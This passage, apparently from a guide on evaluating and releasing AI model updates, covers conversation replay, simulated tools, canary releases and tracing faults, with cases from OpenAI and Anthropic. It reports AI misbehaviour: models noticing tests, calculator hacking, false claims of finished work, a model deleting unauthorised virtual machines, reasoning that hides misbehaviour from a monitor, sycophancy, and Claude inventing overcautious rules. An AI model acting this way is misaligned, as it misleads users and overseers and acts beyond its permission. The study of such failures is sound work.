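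Changed inputs are harder to fix, although using recent conversations may help. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began. The typical week-to-week variation in a behaviour's rate under one model was larger than the typical change between successive models. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of that variation, but it suggests that old traffic can be a poor guide to current rates even when the model stays the same.

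### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replayed conversations should look less like tests than ordinary test questions do, because real people wrote them. To measure this, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete records of real conversations, replayed conversations and ordinary tests, and asked it which were tests. They also searched the chain of thought for signs that the model had noticed, without being asked, that it was being tested.

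| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 judges the record to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests; 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning concerns grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The model could often recognize ordinary tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

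These results are strong evidence for chats, but GPT-5.2 was replaying its own traffic, so they don't show whether a candidate model detects that another model wrote the earlier replies.

Results for coding agents were worse. OpenAI (2026) replayed coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and reported the results in the GPT-6 Astra system card, a report on safety tests published with the model. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic.

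The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's own behavior rather than a flaw in the replay. To separate the two, OpenAI would need the rate in Astra's real traffic. The system card reports that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in production and in replay, which suggests that the size of the gap depends on what the researchers look for. The close match from June 2026 may not hold for a newer model or a different kind of work.

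### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent's next reply may involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files, databases and web pages that have changed since the original conversation. The operator can't connect the candidate model to live systems, because it might delete a customer's order or send an email during the test. OpenAI therefore has another language model write what each tool would have returned.

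Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original record, so that an identical call gets an identical result and temporary failures happen again.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator can run commands.
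- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

To test realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that can't tell them apart would pick the simulated ending half the time. The GPT-5.4 judge picked it 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them.

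That figure is close to perfect, but it probably overstates how realistic the simulator is. The researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's in turn, which partly fitted the simulator to this judge. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The study included only tasks for which OpenAI could restore all the code, and tasks that depend on outside systems may be harder to imitate.

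A shop could use the same approach for its refund agent. If the candidate looks up the same order as the old agent, the simulator returns the recorded result. If it looks up a different order, the simulator needs a copy of the database from that day, or it will have to invent a result. The refund tool should only simulate payments. The original record becomes less useful as the candidate's actions diverge from the old agent's.

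### Public conversations for outsiders

Outside researchers without OpenAI's traffic can replay conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic's research partners used to try out their questions. WildChat holds a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. Using WildChat, they identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat forecasts are useful for telling rare failures from common ones, but they are weak evidence for choosing between two similar models.

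In their companion study of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with agents and tools as for the rest. WildChat is old and consists mostly of short chats. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Calculator hacking was one of the six behaviours, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often on WildChat as in real use, so replaying public conversations can still reveal a particular fault of this kind.

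Researchers can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

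Petri tests for serious misconduct such as deception, whereas WildChat is mostly everyday use. The researchers say both may simply be measuring how often a model makes mistakes or follows instructions badly. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3, an older judge, hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI now uses replay in its regular safety reports. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed GPT-5.4 conversations through the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that by the next release, the company had changed the simulation too much to compare the resulting forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. The fifth step was therefore missing for GPT-5.5. An operator can avoid this by keeping the old graders and software running until it has checked the last forecast.

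For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company focused on changes between two replays rather than absolute rates. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. It also forecast about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty. Each change was significant at the 10% level, without correction for the number of behaviours tested. If the company tracked 20 behaviours, it should expect up to two to pass this test by chance.

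When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic to check the improved simulation, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the content errors, but it could not explain several of the misalignment errors. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but the earlier simulation missed most cases of that behaviour, so only real traffic can show whether it has gone.

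The replay made one accurate forecast about coding agents, that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to. Monitoring inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them and deleted three others without asking.

The replay predicted an improvement for GPT-6 Astra. On 54,218 matched tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies as this serious, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fall of 53%. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 30% to 69%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the fall was about 57%.

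The monitor may explain part of the fall. It relies on the chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Fewer flags could therefore mean better conduct, less visible misconduct, or both. Human checks of a random sample of unflagged actions would help tell these apart.

All of these comparisons with real traffic come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat them without its private conversations. They can check how accurate OpenAI's forecasts are only if it keeps publishing the forecasts before a release and the real rates afterwards.

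### What old conversations leave out

Replay can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in a replay of a million. A stratified sample with extra risky-looking conversations would help only if the operator can guess which kinds of conversation are risky. Operators still need tests with deliberately difficult prompts to find rare and serious failures.

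Old conversations also contain only what people asked of the old system. Suppose the shop's new agent can pay refunds directly, while the old one could only pass requests to staff. Customers will soon learn to press the new agent for refunds, and no recorded conversation shows how they will do it. The shop can write test cases for this itself, but it won't know how common these attempts are until customers use the new agent.

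## Releasing an update in stages and deciding whether to withdraw it

Some faults appear only in real use, so operators release updates in stages to limit how many people a fault affects before someone notices it. The shop could use the five stages below and return to the old version at any point.

| Stage | Who gets the new version's replies | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
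| Internal use | Staff | Crashes, odd tone, clumsy tool use | Things that customers do and staff don't |
| Shadow run | Nobody | Speed, cost, errors, replies to today's requests | How users react |
| Canary release | A small share of users, perhaps 1% | Large faults in real use | Small changes and rare behaviour |
| A/B test | One of two randomly chosen groups | Which version does better on the chosen measures | Anything those measures leave out |
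| Wider release, with waiting periods | A growing share, then everyone | Rare faults and slow ones | Faults that users like |

### Internal use and shadow runs

Staff who test an update know that it is unfinished and can describe faults precisely, but they aren't typical users and may not be running the version customers will get. The caching bug in Claude Code got past code reviews, several kinds of automated test and internal use. It affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

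In a *shadow run*, the operator copies live requests to the new version and discards its replies, while users still get the old version's replies. Traefik's *Canary Deployments*, a guide from a maker of traffic-routing software, suggests copying a percentage of the traffic before any user is given the new version. Unlike a replay, a shadow run uses today's requests and can use the real servers, so it can reveal problems such as nine-second replies on a busy Monday. Neither method can show how users would respond to the new version.

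A shadow copy of an agent must not act on live systems. If both versions of the refund agent receive the same complaint and both can pay, the customer gets two refunds. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running online services, similarly warns that artificial test traffic on a billing system could charge real credit cards. The shop can reuse the simulated tools from its replay for anything that pays, sends or deletes. Lookups are safer but can still distort the results. If the two versions share a cache, one may look faster than it is because the other has just fetched the same answers.

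Shadow runs also create a privacy problem, because they make a second copy of users' messages. If the new model comes from a different company, the shop would be sending customers' conversations to that company, possibly without their consent.

tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026), a post on an engineer's blog, recommends shadow runs for major changes and not for minor prompt edits, because matching up the two sets of replies takes work. That saves effort, but the line on reply length in Claude Code would probably have counted as a minor edit.

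### How much traffic a canary needs

In a *canary release*, a small share of users get the new version while the rest stay on the old one. tianpan.co suggests starting at 1% of users, or 0.1% where mistakes are costly, and moving to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% if nothing goes wrong.

The operator has to measure the old and new versions separately. In Google's example, the new version (the canary) receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests. That adds only one percentage point to the failure rate of the whole service, which the operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Comparing the service before and after the change is also risky, since after a Monday release it would compare weekend traffic with weekday traffic.

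Suppose 2.0% of the old version's replies fail, for instance because a tool call breaks or the reply comes back empty, and the true rate for the new version is 2.4%. With the sample-size formula used earlier for separate samples, the number of requests each version needs is

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(0.020 \times 0.980 + 0.024 \times 0.976)}{0.004^2} \approx 21{,}000$$

The table applies the same formula to three invented faults. It assumes that the canary gets 1% of traffic and that the operator compares it with an equally large group on the old version.

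| Change in the rate | Requests per version | Time at 1 million requests a day | Time at 20,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | About 45 | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
| 2.0% to 2.4% | About 21,000 | 2 days | 3½ months |
| 2 to 4 per 100,000 | About 1.2 million | 4 months | 16 years |

A small canary is therefore good at catching a badly broken release but nearly useless for detecting a rare behaviour such as a wrong refund promise. Comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic helps somewhat, because the old version's rate then has almost no random error. In the second case, the canary would need about 11,600 requests instead of 21,000. A small shop could also move to an even split once the first few hundred requests look normal. It would get its answer in about two days, but half its customers would be exposed to the new version.

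### Assigning users instead of requests

If the shop assigned each request at random, one customer could get replies from both versions in a single conversation. The new agent might offer a refund that the old one denies two messages later. The comparison would also be less reliable, because the old agent would be continuing from text that the new one wrote. Google describes the same problem in ordinary software, where the canary's reply changes the client's next request, which then goes to the old version.

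The usual solution is to hash each account's pseudonym and use the result to pick the version, so that the same person always gets the same one. The shop can then also measure outcomes for each customer, not just each reply, such as whether a customer comes back the following month. When colleagues share conversations, the shop should assign their whole company to one version.

Assigning users rather than individual requests to each version makes each request less informative, because one person's requests resemble each other. If each user sends $m$ requests and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the required number of requests rises by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For example, with invented values of ten requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each version needs about 40,000 requests from 4,000 users.

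### Stop rules

A *stop rule* states in advance which result will pause or reverse a release. Without one, people who have worked on an update for months will have to decide whether a bad number is bad enough, and they can usually find a reason to wait another day. The shop's rules might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| The agent pays one refund without authority | Return to the old version immediately |
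| Failed replies rise, on a test that allows for repeated looks | Return to the old version automatically |
| The typical reply takes 30% longer for an hour | Pause, and keep the canary at its present size |
| A tester says the agent feels wrong | Pause until a named manager has read examples and written down a decision |
| The planned sample is incomplete on the planned date | Wait; don't move to the next step |

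Software can carry out the simpler rules. *Use canary traffic shifting*, a page in the Amazon Web Services documentation, describes sending part of the traffic, for example 25%, to the new version and then waiting through a "baking period". If any preset alarm goes off during that period, all traffic returns to the old version.

Google advises ranking possible measures by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. The measurement period also has to fall within the canary period, because in a 30-minute canary, a count of errors over the past hour includes errors from before the release.

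Operators should also test the withdrawal rules. arc42, a reference site on software quality, suggests releasing a deliberately faulty build, such as one with a 5% error rate, to see whether the system withdraws it before the first step ends.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these stages in place when it released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI says it trained the model with reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals to score the model's replies and makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

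The update generally did well in tests on fixed datasets, and users seemed to like it in a small A/B test, which compares randomly assigned groups on the old and new versions. The expert testers who had doubts were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test that could determine whether the update was sycophantic, so it chose to rely on the dataset and A/B results rather than its testers' impressions.

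OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI watched the update closely for two days, but only after releasing it to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Pausing the rollout at 5% of users for two days would have exposed at most about 25 million of them, and complaints from a group that large would probably have been just as clear.

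### Why the A/B test approved the fault

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and how much people used the product. The new training reward was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and this appears as an improvement in a test that uses the same ratings.

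To put invented numbers on this, suppose that users approve of 60% of the flattering replies they rate and 50% of the others. The old version flatters in 5% of replies and the new one in 15%. Approval then rises from

$$0.05 \times 60\% + 0.95 \times 50\% = 50.5\%$$

to

$$0.15 \times 60\% + 0.85 \times 50\% = 51.5\%$$

The worse the fault gets, the better the score. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

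OpenAI gives a milder explanation, saying that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail and that it relied too much on short-term feedback. In either case, the remedy is a measure that training hasn't rewarded. A grader could label flattery in both groups' replies, or the operator could ask users a month later whether the advice had been any good. The testers' unease was the only independent measure OpenAI had. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

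OpenAI argues that tests can't predict every problem and that real use helps it find subtle ones, such as changes in tone. It recognised this fault within three days and had removed it within about five. That is a good defence of the company's response, but a weaker one of its decision to release the update, since it already had a warning. The fault may also have been older than the update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". If he was right, monitoring had missed an earlier, milder form of the fault.

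### Whether OpenAI's changes held

OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour concerns even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Volunteers can supply useful complaints, but they select themselves, so their ratings can't replace a randomised test.

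OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI did so even though the model was more capable than its predecessors. However, the decision followed a summer of incidents with AI agents, and a fault in tone might not have stopped the release.

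An update to GPT-5.6 Sol a month earlier is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) discloses that the model did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway because experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies on that subject. It said it would investigate why the two results differed. Once again OpenAI gave a favourable online result more weight than a warning from before the release, but this time it had measured the harmful behaviour itself rather than user satisfaction, which is much better evidence.

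How much this helps depends on the size of the experiment. If 3.7 in every 100,000 replies were unsafe replies about self-harm, as in GPT-5.4's traffic, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 640,000 replies per version. ChatGPT has enough traffic for that, but few other services do.

OpenAI kept its promise to communicate in at least this case. It published the system card and an announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), on the day of the release.

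The models themselves seem to have improved. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies by more than two thirds. It also says the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. Better training could explain this even if OpenAI has not changed how it decides on releases.

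### What makes a rollback hard

An operator of ordinary software can keep the old version running on a second set of machines and switch traffic back to it in moments, though this doubles the number of machines. An AI system has more parts to restore. A second tianpan.co post (2026) notes that the prompt, the weights and the document collection may each have their own version history, and recommends saving them together as one fixed package. If the shop restores September's model but leaves November's prompt in place, customers get an untested combination.

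Stored memory is harder to roll back because it outlives the version that produced it. If the new agent told a customer that her business plan was brilliant, the old agent will read that in the conversation history after the rollback and may keep flattering her. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. An operator that records which version wrote each stored note can find and remove the affected ones, but it can't recall emails the agent has sent or payments it has made.

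Business customers often *pin* a version by requesting a dated model so that its behaviour doesn't change. If a provider withdraws an update by redirecting the general name to an older model, customers who pinned the faulty version will still be using it. The provider must then either leave them with the fault or break its promise not to change a pinned model. A model name can also be misleading when a company uses it for different versions in different products. After the August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol meant the new version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and the July version in Codex.

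Users also become attached to a model. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026) describes a man who started crying when he learned that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o. By then, the model was also the subject of at least 13 lawsuits, according to Tom's Hardware, after reports linked long conversations with it to suicides and other deaths. Those reports don't establish that the model caused the deaths. But OpenAI had ended the April 2025 episode by restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, and a rollback doesn't remove any risks the earlier version already had.

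A developer can't roll back weights that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected model and ask people to switch, but copies of the old one will keep running on machines outside its control. The developer would do better to run the canary and the waiting period on its own servers before publishing the weights.

### Approving updates in advance

Most operators set their own release rules and can change them, but makers of medical AI in the United States can have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve theirs beforehand. Normally, a maker needs a new FDA submission before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has waived this requirement for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA has already authorised.

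The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which was issued on 18 August 2025 and, unlike the statute, isn't binding. It recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The December 2024 edition explains that the methods must include acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and that a plan can cover updates that software applies automatically.

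For example, a company whose software flags suspicious moles might plan to retrain it on pictures from new phone cameras. It could commit to releasing the retrained model only if it finds at least 92% (an invented figure) of the melanomas in a fixed test set. If the model finds 91%, the company can't release it under the plan, however good the other results are. The law also guards against gradual decline. When a company seeks clearance for a later device because it is equivalent to this one, the FDA compares it with the version from before any changes under the plan.

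These plans suit a maker that controls its own model and knows what it wants to change. They work less well when a device runs on another company's language model, because the maker can't describe an update that its supplier hasn't announced. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* identifies such updates as one of the difficulties behind the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

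The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices includes shadow deployment among the possible forms of evidence, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also raises the possibility that device makers will need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. The paper changes no policy, so the 2025 guidance still applies. A maker that rents its model would be wise to pin the version and test any replacement before switching.

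## Tracing a reported fault to its cause

Engineers usually learn about faults that get through a staged release from complaints, which describe symptoms and seldom causes. In the second half of 2025, for example, some users of Claude and some users of OpenAI's Codex saw replies switch into another language. The cause at Anthropic was a misconfiguration on one type of server, while the cause at OpenAI was a bug in code that restricts which tokens the model may pick. Engineers therefore need a procedure that works before they know what kind of fault they are looking for.

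### From complaint to repair

Suppose customers tell the shop that its refund agent has become forgetful. An engineer could work through six steps:

1. Group the complaints by symptom and by the date the trouble began, and find the log record behind each one.
2. Compare the dates with a record of every change to the model, prompt, settings, servers, tools and refund policy, including changes that nobody expected to affect replies.
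3. Split the failure rate by version, server pool, product and session age, using the metadata in the logs.
4. Reproduce the fault in a test, under the conditions in which it seems most common.
5. Remove the suspected causes one at a time, rerunning the same test after each removal.
6. Release the repair, then check that it has reached every server and every installed copy, and that the failure rate in the affected group is back at its old level.

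If the engineer finds that the agent has forgotten things only since Tuesday, and only in web chats more than an hour old, there may be two changes to test instead of forty.

### Why an average hides a severe fault

Splitting the results matters because a fault can ruin a small part of the traffic and barely move the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent normally completes 80% of its tasks, and that a fault cuts this to 40% for 0.8% of requests. The overall success rate falls by

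$$0.008 \times (80 - 40) = 0.32 \text{ points}$$

By the sample-size formula used earlier for separate samples, detecting that fall takes

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.797 \times 0.203)}{0.0032^2} \approx 245{,}000$$

tasks per version. On the affected servers alone, the fall is 40 points, and about 20 tasks per version are enough:

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.40 \times 0.60)}{0.40^2} \approx 20$$

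The operator rarely knows beforehand which servers to check, so it has to test all of them and then retest the suspicious server pools on new tasks to rule out false alarms.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

The 0.8% in that example comes from a real fault. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature, a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). These servers gave worse replies to ordinary, shorter requests. According to Anthropic, the mistake affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

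About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Some users therefore got one bad reply after another while others saw nothing wrong, and their public accounts contradicted each other.

Two more faults began in late August. The misconfiguration behind the stray Thai and Chinese characters also put obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine, but only through Anthropic's own service. Customers using the same models through Amazon or Google were not affected. Such a difference suggests that the cause is in the servers rather than the model weights.

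The last fault, which dates back to December 2024, was in the step that picks the next token. The model calculated its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) converted some of the operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the choices. Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

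The workaround had been hiding another bug. The software used an approximate routine to find the most probable tokens quickly, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations the routine returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and later saw complaints about Opus 3 that matched it. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, which is sensible when a change is easy to undo. It then switched to the exact routine, which was only slightly slower.

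### Why tests and canaries missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small canary groups first. It says its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes one line of nonsense may fix the error after the program fails and still pass the test, but a user who watched this happen could reasonably complain.

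Canary groups had another weakness here, because they test a change only under the conditions on the day they run. The routing fault was small when it began and grew more than three weeks later, after a load balancing change that nobody thought of as a model update. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that change.

Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the faulty replies, but metadata might have been enough to find the routing fault. A count of short requests by server pool contains no private text and would have shown short requests arriving at servers meant for long ones.

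### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

The three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 overlapped in much the same way. Anthropic gives these dates:

| Change | Active | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
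| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

From 11 to 15 April, none of the three was active in the current version. Complaints about those days would either have another cause or come from users who hadn't yet installed the repaired version, so an engineer would have to split them by version as well as by date.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because high effort sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had found medium effort slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. It told users about the change in the product, but most kept the new default, and some later complained about the results.

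The deletion fault was an accident. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each turn, so that the reasons for its previous edits stay in its context. After an idle hour, the conversation is no longer in the server's cache, and the server must process all of it again. Anthropic meant to reduce this processing by removing old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the program removed it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message during a tool call, even the reasoning behind the current task was removed.

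Each deletion also made the next request miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. An engineer sorting complaints by symptom would probably have separated those about forgetfulness from those about usage limits, though one bug seems to have caused both.

Staff then had trouble reproducing the fault, partly because it appeared only after an idle hour and a display change hid it, even in the public version. An experiment with message queues that was running only on the company's internal systems added to the difficulty. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards it gave the faulty code to two of its models for review, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 didn't. Opus 4.7's success is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which code to give it.

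The length limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply. One of the broader tests Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Even then, the repair needed checking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script countered five habits at once and the user ran no controlled comparison, so the result is weak evidence about the length limit. Prompt hashes in the logs would show whether the old wording was still in use.

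### What users found in their own logs

Claude Code stores session files on the user's computer, so heavy users could investigate the fault. The best-known attempt, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev identifies as a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. Claude counted the data and wrote the post.

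The clearest finding is that the agent began reading files less often before changing them. It made 6.6 reads per edit up to 12 February, 2.8 in the following weeks and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%. These figures come from recorded actions, so they don't depend on anyone's impression of quality.

The analysis attributes the drop in quality to a cut in the model's reasoning, noting that reasoning text disappeared from the logs at the same time, in early March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this was only a display change and that the model still reasoned, though the local files no longer recorded it. He named two other changes that would have affected how long the model reasoned: the lower default effort, and a setting introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February that lets the model adjust how much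 it reasons.

The weekly figures fit the February setting better than the March changes. Reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. But Opus 4.6 was also a new model with its own patterns of behavior, and the logs don't separate the model's effects from the setting's. The March figures are even harder to interpret because the user went from at most three sessions at a time to sometimes ten or more, on more projects. One person's logs can therefore show quite precisely when a change happened without showing what caused it.

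Cherny later read five conversations that other users had submitted and described them in a second post. He says the metadata showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the default setting as the cause. The turns in which Claude had made things up, such as a version number or a list of software packages, contained no reasoning, while turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested switching off the adaptive setting for now. One user said this helped enormously, but another still got poor results. Five conversations chosen because they went wrong can suggest a cause, but to test it he would also need to know how often turns without reasoning are correct.

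Outsiders also lack the provider's record of changes, and some changes are secret. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic restricted the model's answers to some questions about language-model research without telling users, as Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports. The company withdrew the hidden limits on 10 June and admitted that hiding them had been a mistake.

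In November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning projects. Anthropic denied it and blamed part of the trouble on excessive caution: Claude makes up rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. The company had seen the same behavior in its own work and in tasks unrelated to AI research, which counts against deliberate sabotage. Still, users had good reason to be suspicious after June.

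Some of the accusers had asked Claude to explain itself and published its apologies. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that start-up founder Drew Breunig objected that these apologies prove nothing, because the model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even for a correct decision.

### When there is no single cause

OpenAI had a similar wave of complaints about Codex in autumn 2025 and put a team on it full time for a week. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault. It moved all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers use and removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn a piece of software on for some users), so that there were fewer things left to suspect. Then it tested one hypothesis after another:

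| Suspect | Finding |
|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse results; OpenAI removed it |
| Summarising a long conversation to free space | Accuracy falls with each summary in a session, and more sessions were using them |
| The code that restricts token choice | A bug made replies change language, in under 0.25% of sessions |
| Two extra line breaks in each request | No effect on performance |
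| Two months of prompt changes | No regression found |
| Web search | No regression found |

The team suspected older hardware partly because of a statistical model that predicted which users stopped using Codex from the hardware, software version, time of day and other details of their requests. Such a model can find patterns that nobody would think to look for, but users leave for many reasons, so the team also tested each type of hardware. The test results agreed with the model.

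Customers had also been connecting more tools to Codex, and OpenAI recommends simpler setups for the best results, so some of the decline may have come from how people used the product. Tibo gives no sample sizes for the tests that found nothing, so they could have missed a drop of a point or two.

### Debugging without reading everyone's chats

An operator with strict privacy rules has four main ways to examine a fault.

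| Method | What engineers see | Best for | Main limit |
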